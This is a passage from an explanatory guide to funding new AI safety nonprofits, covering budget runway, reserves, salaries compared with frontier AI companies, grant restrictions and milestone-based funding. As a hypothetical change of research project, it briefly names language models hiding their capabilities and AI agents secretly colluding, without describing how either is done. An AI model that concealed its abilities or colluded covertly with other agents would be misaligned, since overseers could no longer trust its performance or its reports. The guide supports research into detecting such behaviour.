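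The runway depends much less on the choice of sponsor than on salaries. In the example, it would be about 15.8 months with a 5% fee, 15 months with a 10% fee and about 14.3 months with a 15% fee. Founders with their own charity would avoid the fee and gain 1.2 months, but they would have to pay for their own accountant and lawyer.

### What budgets commonly miss

Apollo Research found that most of its hiring rounds took three months from the job advertisement to the new employee's start, a delay that founders often overlook. To have researchers working by month 5, the hypothetical founders would have to advertise at the beginning of month 2, while they are still setting up the organization. A candidate with a long notice period could start even later.

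Late hiring extends the runway but leaves less time for research before the renewal deadline. If the researchers start two months late, the money lasts about 16 months instead of 15.3, because the organization saves two months of their pay. But if a funder takes six months to decide on renewal, the researchers will have worked for only two months by the deadline, instead of 3.3, so the founders will have less to show.

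Computing bills can rise in the middle of a grant as the team moves from small experiments to larger models. If the monthly bill doubles to $30,000 from month 7, the runway falls from 15.3 months to 13.8. The renewal deadline for a slow funder moves up to 5.8 months, just before the larger bills begin, so founders who wait to see those bills will miss it.

If a team receives dollars and pays salaries in another currency, a weaker dollar shortens the time its grant will last. If everyone's pay becomes 10% more expensive in dollars, the grant in the example runs out almost a month sooner. The founders can reduce this risk by converting some of the money early, but they won't benefit on that portion if the dollar rises.

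Late payment causes problems within the first month, especially outside the United States, where the money can take longer to arrive. If the hypothetical founders start work on the agreed date but the money arrives two months late, they have to find $100,000 elsewhere or go unpaid. The grant will eventually cover those costs, but a landlord or employee may not be willing to wait.

Founders should also plan for getting only part of what they ask for. Timaeus received $80,680 of the $670,000 it requested, which was less than one month of its proposed spending. Hoogland reported that Timaeus didn't try to complete all four planned projects, partly because it lacked money and partly because the team's priorities changed. Other funders kept the organization going.

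### What a reserve is for

The two months' reserve in the example would let the organization close properly after a rejection. Staff need pay during their notice periods, and one month's notice for all four would cost $60,000 at the lower salaries. The organization also has to end its lease, finish its accounts and write up unfinished research so that other people can use it. If the funder approves the application, the organization can spend the reserve on its normal operations.

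Founders expect to spend some of a buffer for unexpected costs while the organization is running, so it may not all be there if the organization has to close. Few budgets separate this buffer from a reserve for closing. Catalyze Impact's original plan for an incubator added a 15% buffer of $83,000, bringing the total to $635,000. A buffer that made up the same share of the $1.2 million grant would be about $157,000, close to the $160,000 needed for two months at the lower salaries. Catalyze eventually raised about $130,000 and ran a reduced program, so it may never have had the buffer.

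Timaeus budgeted $85,000 in a single line for its buffer and sponsorship costs. If its sponsor charged 5% to 10%, that left $18,000 to $51,500 for unexpected costs, roughly one to three weeks of the proposed spending.

Mox, a community space for AI safety in San Francisco, asked donors in 2026 for money to continue operating and build a reserve. It expected to spend $30,000 a month more than it earned, so its $200,000 target for six months left about $20,000 for the reserve. Its total expenses were about $130,000 a month, so if tenants and members stopped paying, that reserve would last less than a week. Organizations that earn some of their income should base their reserve on their total expenses, because their revenue could disappear just when they need the reserve.

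A funder has good reasons to hesitate before funding a reserve. Two months' reserve takes up 13% of the grant at the lower salaries and 23% at the higher ones. The same $160,000 could pay for two of BlueDot Impact's average Seed Grants. A comfortable reserve might also keep a failing organization running for longer. If the grant has a fixed end date, the founders may have to return the unspent money just when they need it to close the organization.

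The funder could instead keep one emergency pool for all its grantees. Ten organizations are unlikely to close in the same month, so a shared pool could be much smaller than ten separate reserves. But founders can rely on the pool only if the funder has promised the money in advance and can pay it within days.

Without such a promise, they may have to raise emergency money from scratch. Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* (2026) is a request for bridge funding from a group in that position. Lyptus had published its first major work in April 2026 and was growing to a team of three, but it had run out of money. It needed to keep the team together while it registered as a charity and prepared larger applications. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists a $100,000 bridge grant to Lyptus that same month. At the example's lower salaries, the grant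 would pay three people for a little over two months.

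## What can a first budget pay people, compared with frontier AI companies?

A well-funded AI safety nonprofit can match the salaries at some frontier AI companies but not their equity, because a charity has no shares to give. Equity makes up most of what the average employee costs OpenAI and Anthropic. The million-dollar pay figures in headlines usually include equity as well as salary and bonuses, so they overstate how much cash a nonprofit would need to compete.

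### Salaries for similar jobs

Job advertisements allow the closest comparison, because nonprofits and companies recruit for similar safety research in the San Francisco Bay Area. FAR.AI, a nonprofit institute with more than 30 staff, has advertised for a *Research Engineer* and a *Research Scientist*. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, has advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

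Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) and a *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026). Google DeepMind advertised for a *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), a *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment*, and a *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026).

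| Employer | Role | Location | Salary | Bonus | Equity | Online in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Engineer | Berkeley or remote | $100,000–$190,000 | | No | January 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Scientist | Berkeley or remote | $120,000–$190,000 | | No | April 2026 |
| METR | Researcher | Berkeley | $250,000–$450,000 | | No | March 2026 |
| METR | Evaluation staff | Berkeley | $286,000–$503,000 | | No | August 2026 |
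| Google DeepMind | Safety scientist | San Francisco | $174,000–$253,000 | | Yes | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety engineer | United States | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target | Yes | August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Senior safety scientist | Mountain View or London | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% target | Yes | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Oversight researcher | San Francisco | $250,000–$445,000 | For some staff | Yes | May 2026 |
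| OpenAI | Misalignment researcher | San Francisco | $295,000–$445,000 | For some staff | Yes | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher or engineer | San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | | Yes | March 2026 |

METR's salaries are close to OpenAI's and higher than Google DeepMind's for all but senior staff. An engineer at the top of DeepMind's ordinary range who earned the target bonus would get about $291,000 in cash, only $5,000 more than METR's lowest salary for evaluation work.

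FAR.AI's maximum salary for research scientists is $160,000 below Anthropic's minimum, although FAR.AI's range also covers remote staff in cheaper places. In May 2024, Anthropic offered $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity for an administrator to manage calendars and process expenses, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Almost two years later, FAR.AI offered research scientists at most $190,000, without equity.

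These ranges cover people with very different experience, and companies can pay more than they advertise. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* (2026) lists base salaries from US government filings on foreign recruits. They range from $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists and $210,000 to $460,000 for research engineers.

METR's pay has also risen quickly. In April 2025, METR advertised pay of $158,000 to $276,000. By December, it offered a *Research Stream Lead* a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. Both ends of the range were around 60% higher, though the two jobs may not have been equally senior. A founder who copies a budget from early 2025 could badly underestimate what experienced researchers now expect.

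Neither METR nor FAR.AI is new, and many first budgets allow for lower pay than either offers. Timaeus's pay, for example, still started at $70,000 in late 2025. Resolution, which has a $160 million grant, is an exception among new organizations. It describes its pay as "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but says it won't match frontier companies' equity.

### Bonuses and shares

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees. This figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. OpenAI also told staff it would no longer require them to work there for six months before any of their equity vested (became theirs to keep).

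The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary separate wages from equity. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) divides the 2025 totals among 110 London staff, for an average of about £791,000 in wages and £1.5 million in equity. The wage figure is well above any salary in the job advertisements, so it probably includes bonuses. OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses in August 2025, and a few of them received millions.

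Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts average total pay for OpenAI's London staff at $3.1 million, up from $1.47 million a year earlier. That is more than 15 times what Apollo Research budgeted per person in 2023, even though the average includes salespeople and marketers, who probably earn less than the researchers.

OpenAI's employees can't spend all of that $3.1 million. The equity figure is an accounting cost, and because OpenAI isn't publicly traded, staff can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors.

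Anthropic's accounts show a similar split. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports personnel costs of $1.711 billion for July to September 2026, of which about $1.1 billion was stock-based pay. The rest, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, is about $115,000 for each of around 5,300 staff for the quarter, or $461,000 a year.

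The equity part comes to about $208,000 per person for the quarter, which is too low. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't yet counted its restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive if they stay long enough and, at Anthropic, if the company goes public.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) values the employee options and stock units at nearly $44 million per current employee. But holdings vary enormously, and early employees gained far more than recent ones because options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year let holders buy shares for an average of 52 cents.

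A researcher choosing between a nonprofit and a new job at Anthropic today shouldn't expect the Anthropic job to make her $44 million. The figure is more relevant to a founder who hopes to recruit Anthropic's current employees.

Meta's most famous offers are even less useful for comparison. In 2025 it offered top executives and researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. A founder can't match these offers, and they are a poor guide to what Meta pays for ordinary safety research.

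### Founders' pay

Founders' salaries at the frontier companies vary too much to be a useful benchmark. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). He also received stock units and options worth about $13.3 million, plus $4 million in other compensation, mostly for personal security. At OpenAI, Sam Altman has a salary of about $76,000 and no equity, according to Fortune (2026).

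US charities disclose the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff in annual tax filings. These appear months after the financial year ends, so a new nonprofit can easily spend its whole first grant before its founders' pay becomes public. If it operates through a fiscal sponsor, it may have no filing of its own.

A filing shows that OpenAI, then a nonprofit with very rich backers, spent $11 million in 2016, its first year. More than $7 million of that went on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*, and one top researcher received over $1.9 million.

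### What funders will support

Coefficient Giving tells Tailwind applicants that new organizations' budgets should "pay founders properly" and allow salaries that compete for top talent. It invites people to get in touch even if pay is their main hesitation, since it usually finds a solution. It also encourages existing grantees to consider raising salaries.

Coefficient hasn't published a pay scale or a maximum for Tailwind, so founders should probably ask whether "competitive" means FAR.AI's salaries or Anthropic's before they submit a budget. Coefficient expects to reject many good proposals, and an expensive team will have to look worth the money.

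Coefficient's policy makes sense for a funder with more money than people to spend it on. Coefficient calls talent the most important constraint and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Funders with less money have to economize. BlueDot Impact's average Seed Grant would cover METR's lowest evaluation salary, plus payroll taxes and benefits, for less than three months.

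### How many researchers $2 million employs

The table shows how many people an organization could employ for 18 months with $2 million, Tailwind's pre-seed maximum, at the midpoint of each of three advertised salary ranges. As in the earlier budget, employment costs add 20% to each salary. The last row also subtracts an 8% sponsor fee and $20,000 a month for computing and overheads.

| | FAR.AI scientist | METR researcher | Anthropic alignment researcher |
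|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint salary | $155,000 | $350,000 | $425,000 |
| Cost per person for 18 months | $279,000 | $630,000 | $765,000 |
| People, if everything goes on staff | 7.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| People, after the fee, computing and overheads | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

These totals include the founders, who also need salaries. Two founders who paid themselves Anthropic's midpoint would run out of money shortly before the 18 months ended, even if they hired no one.

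The 20% is probably too high for the best-paid staff, because some payroll taxes stop rising above a certain salary and health insurance costs about the same for everyone. At 10%, a grant spent only on staff would employ 2.9 people at Anthropic's midpoint instead of 2.6. The difference between FAR.AI's pay and METR's has a much larger effect on how many people the grant could employ.

### The argument over high salaries

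Many of the people a new organization most wants already have well-paid jobs. Coefficient thinks frontier company staff in particular could often do more good by starting their own projects, and a salary close to their current one would remove one reason to stay. METR's raises suggest it thought its old salaries were too low. But its job advertisements can't show whether the raises attracted better researchers, or whether the same people would have accepted less pay.

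Equity is harder to match. Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, so an employee who leaves early may give up shares that are worth far more than any nonprofit salary and that a first grant couldn't replace.

Employees whose shares have vested may hardly need a salary. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, although Reuters couldn't verify this. High nonprofit salaries probably matter most to experienced researchers who aren't rich and are willing to give up future shares, but can't afford a large cut in monthly income. Some may also want extra pay for taking a less secure job.

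Better pay could also bring in founders who have no savings. Someone supporting a family in Berkeley can't easily live on $70,000 a year unless they have other money, such as from a recent sale of shares. This is a good reason to pay $150,000 instead of $70,000, but a much weaker reason to pay $400,000, which is well beyond what most founders need to live on.

The strongest objection to high salaries is that a grant can employ fewer people. A researcher on METR's midpoint salary has to achieve about 2.3 times as much as one on FAR.AI's to justify the cost. If each also uses $60,000 of computing a year, the ratio falls to just under two, because computing adds the same amount to the cost of both. Higher salaries therefore make more sense in a team that spends heavily on computing.

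An exceptional researcher might easily be worth two others, for instance by choosing a better problem. But safety research has no agreed measure of output, so a founder has to judge this for each candidate. Some work also needs several people, however good each one is.

A founder could pay one experienced researcher $350,000 and the others $155,000. $2 million spent entirely on staff would then employ almost six people for 18 months, compared with seven if everyone earned the lower salary. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for one person who can guide the rest. The others may resent the difference, though, and if they negotiated raises, the organization would soon lose what it saved by paying them less.

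High salaries at one nonprofit can also make hiring harder for others. METR and FAR.AI both recruit in Berkeley, and a FAR.AI scientist on the maximum salary would gain at least $60,000 a year by moving to METR. FAR.AI has still grown to more than 30 staff since 2022, though it may have lost some people over pay.

High pay is easier to justify when founders use it to recruit from outside safety research, because those hires add to the number of researchers in the field. Hiring a researcher from another safety nonprofit helps the field only if she does better work in the new job. But it's hard to offer salaries that attract outsiders without also attracting staff from other safety nonprofits. Coefficient could give those nonprofits larger grants, but the ones that depend on smaller donors might have to accept losing staff.

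Critics of high pay also worry that it attracts people who care less about the mission. A nonprofit has some protection because anyone who mainly wants to get rich can earn more at a frontier company, if they can get a job there. But someone at an ordinary software firm might still apply to METR purely for the raise.

Low pay is also an unreliable test of commitment, because it favors people who can afford to work for less. Some committed researchers may prefer to earn a lot at a company and give much of it away. Anthropic offers to match some of the equity its employees donate.

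Anthropic reportedly has the same worry about its own recruits. According to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026), it asks applicants how they would react if the company abandoned its AI research for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One anonymous applicant said he admitted he wouldn't be happy. A nonprofit could ask candidates how they would feel about a pay cut, but anyone who badly wants the job can guess which answer the nonprofit wants.

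## Can the organization spend the money as it chooses?

A new organization usually has less freedom to choose how it spends a grant than an established one. A funder that can't judge the founders by their past work has to judge their plan, so it often funds that specific plan and expects them to ask before changing it. General operating support gives founders much more freedom, within legal limits.

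### How a restriction works

A restricted grant starts with a purpose clause, which states what the money is for. Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, as of July 2026, allows recipients to use a grant only for the project they described, unless Manifund approves something else in advance. The wording matters because a grant "to test whether language models hide what they can do" covers much less than a grant for "research on deception in AI systems". Founders should try to agree on the broader version before they sign, when they lose nothing by asking.

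The approved budget can limit how the founders do their work, in addition to the grant's purpose, which limits what they work on. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a large US funder, attaches the budget to the grant agreement, along with plans for outcomes and payments, according to its *Grant Management Overview*.

For example, the hypothetical organization with a $1.2 million grant planned to spend about $798,000 on staff and $230,000 on computing. If AI agents turned out to do much of the work well, the founders might hire one researcher instead of two. That would free about $170,000 for computing, an increase of almost three-quarters. The grant's purpose wouldn't change, but at Coefficient Giving a shift this large would probably need the program officer's agreement.

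An organization also has to account for restricted money separately from the rest. Suppose a group has $500,000 in the bank, of which $400,000 is only for a training course. If its research costs $50,000 a month, it can pay for research for only two months. Staff who work on both projects need to record their time so that each grant pays its share of their wages. The accounting is easy for a group with one grant and one project, but it gets harder with each new funder.

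Manifund, like Coefficient, requires recipients to return unspent money. But its grants run until the recipient marks the project complete, so a slow team doesn't have to return money by a fixed date.

The agreement is stricter about abandoned projects. Manifund may demand repayment if a recipient stops work for any reason or uses the money for something else. For poor progress, Manifund can reclaim only the unspent balance. The agreement sets no such limit for misused money, so a team that switched projects without telling Manifund could, in principle, owe money it had already spent.

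### A better project in month four

Suppose the hypothetical organization has a grant to test whether language models hide what they can do. At the end of month four, the founders decide they could do more good by building a tool that detects AI agents secretly working together. Their two researchers are about to start, and $904,000 is unspent, which is 82% of the money left after the sponsor's fee.

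Under a restricted grant, the founders have to explain the change to the funder in writing and probably submit a new budget. Until they get an answer, they can spend the grant only on the original project. With four staff, the organization spends $80,000 a month, so a six-week wait would cost $120,000. Some of that would pay for finishing experiments and writing up results, but much of it might go to work the founders would rather drop.

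If the funder refuses, the founders can finish the original project or look for separate money for the new one. They could also give up the grant, but would then have to return the unspent money and lose 11.3 months of runway. Most founders would probably finish the original project.

Under general operating support, they could switch the same day. They would still have to explain the decision when they applied for renewal, and would have spent $200,000 on an unfinished project.

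A funder has some good reasons to require an organization to ask before spending a grant on a different project. The funder investigated the original project and knows little about the new one. Founders who have reached the tedious part of a project may find almost any new idea more exciting, and a program officer might know of another team already doing the same work. Writing down the reasons for a change takes only a few hours and might show the founders that those reasons are weak.

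Four months into a grant, the founders know more about the project than anyone at the funder does. If asking to change the plan is slow or embarrassing, they may carry on with work they no longer believe in. The funder never finds out, because nobody sends a request.

How quickly the funder replies therefore matters almost as much as the type of grant. The organization spends about $8,000 while waiting three days for an answer, and $120,000 while waiting six weeks. A funder that approves sensible changes within days gives its grantees most of the freedom of general support. Before signing, founders can ask how long the funder usually takes to approve changes.

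Organizations can also ask for a mixture of project funding and general support. In 2022, the Ford Foundation gave the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group, $525,000, partly as general support and partly for a study of large, multi-year gifts to nonprofits. A new AI safety group could ask for most of its money for one project and a smaller sum to spend as it chooses.

### Who gets general support

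In its 2024 call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support than for project grants, because a whole organization is broader and harder to assess than one project. It typically gave general support to organizations with a proven track record and expected their plans to stay close to the work they had already done well. It also looked for evidence that they kept up-to-date records, maintained a suitable runway and finished projects on time and within budget.

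A new organization has almost none of this evidence, so Open Philanthropy would normally have offered it a project grant. Even an established group had to apply for a project grant if its plans differed greatly from its past successes. General support gave grantees less freedom to change direction than the name suggests. They could spend the money as they chose, but Open Philanthropy selected groups that it expected to keep doing similar work.

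Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, kept the same policy in the 2026 version of the call, which closed on January 25. In its 2025 call for technical research, it similarly offered "general support" to existing research organizations but described its money for new ones only as funding to start them. Apollo Research's history fits this pattern, since it received startup funding first and general support later.

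Project Tailwind is more flexible, though Coefficient Giving doesn't promise general support in any of its three bands. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a pre-seed team that tests a few ideas and then applies for seed funding for the one that works. If the purpose clause reflects this, a pre-seed team that finds a better project in month four can pursue it within the terms of the grant.

Seed founders should check more carefully, because they have already presented Coefficient with a particular plan for an organization, and Coefficient doesn't explain in its published terms how far they may depart from that plan.

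### How other funders compare

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the words "general support" for every grant in its 2026 main round. For a little under half of the roughly 115 entries, including METR and Timaeus, the listed purpose is only "General support". The rest add a project or activity, as in "General support of AI Safety Camp".

The longer wording often makes little difference. AI Safety Camp gets its money through its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, so naming the project stops Ashgro from spending the grant on its other projects. AI Safety Camp can presumably still use the money for any of its own work.

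Some grants name an activity that is only part of the organization's work. In 2025, SFF recommended $79,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network's algorithm design work and $165,000 for its technical research. The network probably couldn't move money freely from one to the other.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks for no reports and generally doesn't track what grantees do. But SFF doesn't pay the grants itself, and the organization that does may set its own requirements, so founders need to read the payer's agreement as well as SFF's announcement.

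Companies get different terms. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a public benefit corporation, pays them under a template letter called *Grant Funding Award*. A company may spend the money only on the purpose in the letter unless it gets written consent. The letter has no budget lines and doesn't require the company to return unspent money, so a broadly worded purpose could leave it a lot of freedom. TamperSec, for instance, received $598,000 in SFF's 2026 round for "hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection", a purpose that probably covers most of what it does.

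Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) had the most detailed conditions. Applicants had to provide an itemized budget and a final project plan before they received any money, and then report twice a year on their spending and achievements. Foresight typically paid the whole sum at once, but might split large, multi-year grants into tranches.

| Funder | What the money is for | Changing the project | Overhead limit | Reports |
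|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, to charities | The organization or a named part of it | Depends on the payer | None set by SFF | Only if the payer asks |
| SFF, to companies | The purpose in the award letter | Written consent | None in the letter | Any listed in the letter |
| Manifund | The described project | Written consent | None in the agreement | Every six months and at the end, on request |
| Foresight, May 2025 | The agreed project plan | Not specified | 10% of direct research costs | Twice a year |

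Manifund's agreement also requires recipients to make their research available to the public under procedures that Manifund sets. A group that studies dangerous capabilities might not want to publish everything, so it should raise this before signing.

### What an overhead limit does

The Foresight Institute limits overhead to 10% of direct research costs, or about 9% of the whole grant. A $300,000 grant can include about $27,000 of overhead. A fiscal sponsor that charged 8% of the grant would take $24,000, leaving about $3,000 for rent, insurance and other overhead. The overhead must also directly support the funded work, so founders can't use it to pay for an office that serves another project.

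Open Philanthropy set the same 10% limit in its 2025 technical call. Coefficient Giving's usual limit for institutions other than universities is 15%. In the hypothetical $1.2 million budget, the sponsor's fee, rent and software come to about $172,500. If all of that counts as overhead, direct costs are about $1,027,500, and the overhead exceeds the 10% limit by about $70,000 and the 15% limit by about $18,000. The founders would have to find the difference elsewhere or persuade the funder to count some of the overhead, perhaps software that only the researchers use, as a direct cost.

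Funders presumably set these limits so that their money goes toward research. The limits make most sense at a university, which already has buildings and accountants and may charge every grant for them. In the technical call, Open Philanthropy offered to give money through a university's gift office if the university waived overhead on gifts. The same limit is much harder on a new nonprofit, which has no other income to cover its rent.

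A funder can also help with overhead by providing resources instead of money. Granted AI, a grant directory, lists Foresight's 2026 program as offering $10,000 to $100,000 along with office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin. An organization that can work in one of those cities might save more on rent than any overhead allowance would cover.

### Which limits are legal

Overhead limits, itemized budgets and restrictions to particular research topics are usually the funder's own rules, which it can waive. It can't waive the requirement under US law that a charity's money be used for charitable purposes, which applies to general support as well.

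Manifund's agreement requires recipients to use the money for religious, charitable, scientific, literary, educational or similar purposes listed in the US tax code. They can't use it to support or oppose a political candidate, or to enrich private individuals improperly. These limits will rarely affect technical researchers, but a policy group needs to be more careful, especially before an election.

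Companies face tighter restrictions because they exist at least partly to make money for their owners. A charity that gave a company unrestricted money would struggle to show that the money served a charitable purpose. Open Philanthropy therefore limited general support to US charities, their foreign equivalents and 501(c)(4)s, which are US nonprofits that may lobby more freely than charities. It would consider restricted grants for projects inside companies, but expected them to be rare.

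Under Tailwind, Coefficient will consider public benefit corporations whose work has a charitable purpose, but doesn't expect to fund other companies. It warns that grants to these corporations take somewhat longer. Founders who form a company so they can raise investment later may therefore give up some freedom over their first grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can recommend money for nonprofits in most countries, but normally funds companies only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Companies elsewhere may have to make stricter commitments, such as releasing their work as open source. SFF says this is to satisfy "US charity laws and norms", which suggests that the law requires only part of it and the rest is caution.

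An organization without charitable status can receive grants through a fiscal sponsor. The sponsor has to make sure the spending is charitable, so it may refuse an expense that the funder would have allowed.

Many donors give through donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which they recommend grants. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that an early-stage group without charitable status would need a sponsor to receive this money. The group would not need one if donors gave through Manifund, a charity that can pay individuals and companies if the work fits its mission.

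### Evidence from other charities

Research on general operating support comes mostly from outside AI safety. The main study is the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (2020), on multiyear general operating support. It draws on surveys of 168 foundation chief executives, 105 program officers and 212 nonprofit leaders, and on 24 interviews, according to the National Center for Family Philanthropy. The foundations in the study each gave away at least $5 million a year.

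Both foundation and nonprofit leaders thought these grants were important. Yet the Center for Effective Philanthropy reported that many foundations gave none, and the others gave them to only a small percentage of their grantees. Most nonprofit leaders saw no downside except that the grants end, according to a passage quoted in Giving Compass' *Foundation Leaders, It's Time to Shrink the Gap Between Words and Deeds*.

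Foundations had long been reluctant to give unrestricted grants. *Nearly Half of Large Foundations Shun Unrestricted Grants, Study Finds* (Wilhelm, 2007) describes an earlier report by the same center. Of 79 foundation chief executives, 49% preferred to fund specific programs, 16% preferred unrestricted grants, and the rest had no preference. Most of the 163 foundations in the report gave operating support to fewer than a fifth of their grantees.

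These surveys are good evidence about what nonprofits want and what foundations do, but much weaker evidence that general support produces better work. Almost anyone would rather receive money with fewer conditions, whether or not it improved their work.

*Multiyear general operating support* (Candid, 2020) explains that the center designed the 2020 study to find out why foundations weren't giving more of these grants, not to test whether the grants work. The Ford Foundation paid the full cost of the study and added more overhead than the researchers had requested.

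Comparing the results of charities with and without general support wouldn't show whether that support improves results either. If other funders choose as Open Philanthropy did, the charities with general support were already more successful before they received it. A better test would be to choose at random which of a group of similar applicants receive general support.

The 2020 findings are also hard to apply to first grants because the study looked at grants that were both unrestricted and multi-year. Nonprofit leaders may have valued the security of those grants as much as the freedom, and a new research group with 12 months of general support gets the freedom without much security.

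New research groups also have different needs from established charities. A charity with ten restricted grants may have no funder willing to pay for its accountant or a new computer system, and general support covers those costs. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nonprofit Survey Aims to Inform Funder Practices* reports that the center's 2024 survey emphasized that general support helps organizations build infrastructure, look after their staff and last longer. A new group whose only grant covers its whole budget doesn't have this problem yet, but it will if its second and third funders each want to pay for a separate project.

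Freedom to change direction is probably more useful to a new group than to an established charity, because new founders have had less time to find out which of their ideas work. But giving them that freedom is also riskier for funders, because they don't have an established charity's record of good judgment. Funders can't use the evidence from established charities to estimate how often new founders would use the freedom well.

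## When does further money depend on milestones?

A funder that can't yet judge a new organization can restrict what the first grant pays for, or commit only part of the money at the start and decide about the rest after seeing some work. The second approach takes several forms, and founders can rely on the later money much more in some than in others.

### Five arrangements

The Foresight Institute can make later tranches for a long or expensive project depend on progress, and grantees report against agreed milestones. For example, a team that gets $300,000 for 18 months in two equal tranches is assured of funding for only about nine months. "Progress" is a loose condition, so founders should settle what it means before they hire anyone whose salary depends on the second payment.

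Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that is conditional on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution lists no research results among the conditions.

This makes sense because Resolution was about a month old and couldn't know how many senior researchers would accept its offers. It also planned to use AI models for part of its theoretical work, so its computing bill would depend on how useful those models became. If hiring goes slowly, Coefficient keeps money that Resolution couldn't yet have spent well. Resolution's announcement gives no hiring targets or dates, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the conditions are.

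The conditions may help explain why this grant took only six weeks, when Coefficient's complex commitments usually take months, because they let Coefficient approve a large plan without first working out how fast Resolution would grow. Resolution credits Coefficient's ability to move quickly and doesn't mention the grant's structure. Research results will matter more when Resolution looks for its next funders, since it plans to raise larger sums from several sources after showing that partly automated alignment research works.

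Open Philanthropy considered renewals under its governance call but did not commit to them in advance. Founders knew from the start how much money they had, but they had to guess, or ask, what evidence would persuade the funder to give more.

Applying early for a top-up puts less of the founders' money at risk than receiving a grant in tranches, since a team that misses the milestone for its second tranche can lose half its budget. If, after three months, the hypothetical organization with a $1.2 million grant took up Coefficient Giving's invitation to apply for Tailwind seed funding, it would have spent $150,000 and still have $954,000. Its two researchers wouldn't have started, so the founders would have to apply with only a prototype or some pilot experiments to show. If Coefficient said no, they would lose some time but none of their existing funding.

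An exit grant is a funder's last grant to an organization it has decided to stop funding. Open Philanthropy gave one to FABRIC, which it had previously funded as part of its work to build the field of catastrophic risk reduction. The grant provided $582,000 for general support, enough for about one year of operations, or $48,500 a month. Crate Free USA, an animal welfare group, received an exit grant of $69,900 over two years.

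A year gives founders time to apply to a slow funder and, if it rejects them, to try another. The two months' reserve in the earlier budget would cover only an orderly closure. But both groups had received earlier support, and founders can't budget for an exit grant unless the funder has promised one.

### Grants that renew by default

Some people in the field have suggested monthly grants that continue until the funder decides to stop them. The funder and the founders would roughly agree on what the work should produce, and the founders would send updates.

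Supporters compare this with ordinary employment. Someone who could lose her job at two weeks' notice often feels more secure than someone who must reapply for it every year, because her job continues unless her employer ends it. The funder can still move its money to a better project, which it couldn't easily do after promising three years of support.

The founders' security would depend mostly on the notice period. With one month's notice, the hypothetical organization would have a final $80,000. With six months' notice, it would have $480,000 and enough time to apply to almost any other funder. But the funder would have to set that much aside for every grantee, and some funders only raise money a year at a time.

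Monthly updates might also favor work that is easy to explain every month. A mathematician who spends four months on an approach that fails may have learned a lot, but her updates will seem to show little progress. The arrangement therefore needs a grant manager who understands the research, and the field has few.

Another suggestion is for grants to taper off. A group that received $1 million one year would automatically get $200,000 the next, whatever the funder thought of its work. If the group spent $80,000 a month, the $200,000 would pay for two and a half months of operations, so the first grant would include a small exit grant.

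### Why funders stage their money

Most of the research on staged funding concerns venture capital. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors monitored firms more often in industries that spent heavily on research and had few tangible assets. He also found that investors gather information periodically and keep the option to stop funding firms that are unlikely to go public.

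A new AI safety group does little except research and owns almost nothing it could sell, so this pattern suggests frequent checks. But the study is about how investors behave, and it isn't evidence that frequent checks would improve a research nonprofit's work.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, explain why the option to stop funding can be so valuable. They imagine a startup that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, less than it costs, so nobody should commit all the money upfront.

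Now suppose an early experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would mean the startup has a 10% chance of success. Any other result would mean the startup will fail. After a good result, the investor can pay $11 million for something worth $100 million on average, a gain of $89 million. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $8.9 million, so the investor should pay for the experiment if it costs less than that. Staging can therefore help founders too, because some long shots would get nothing if the investor had to commit all the money at the start.

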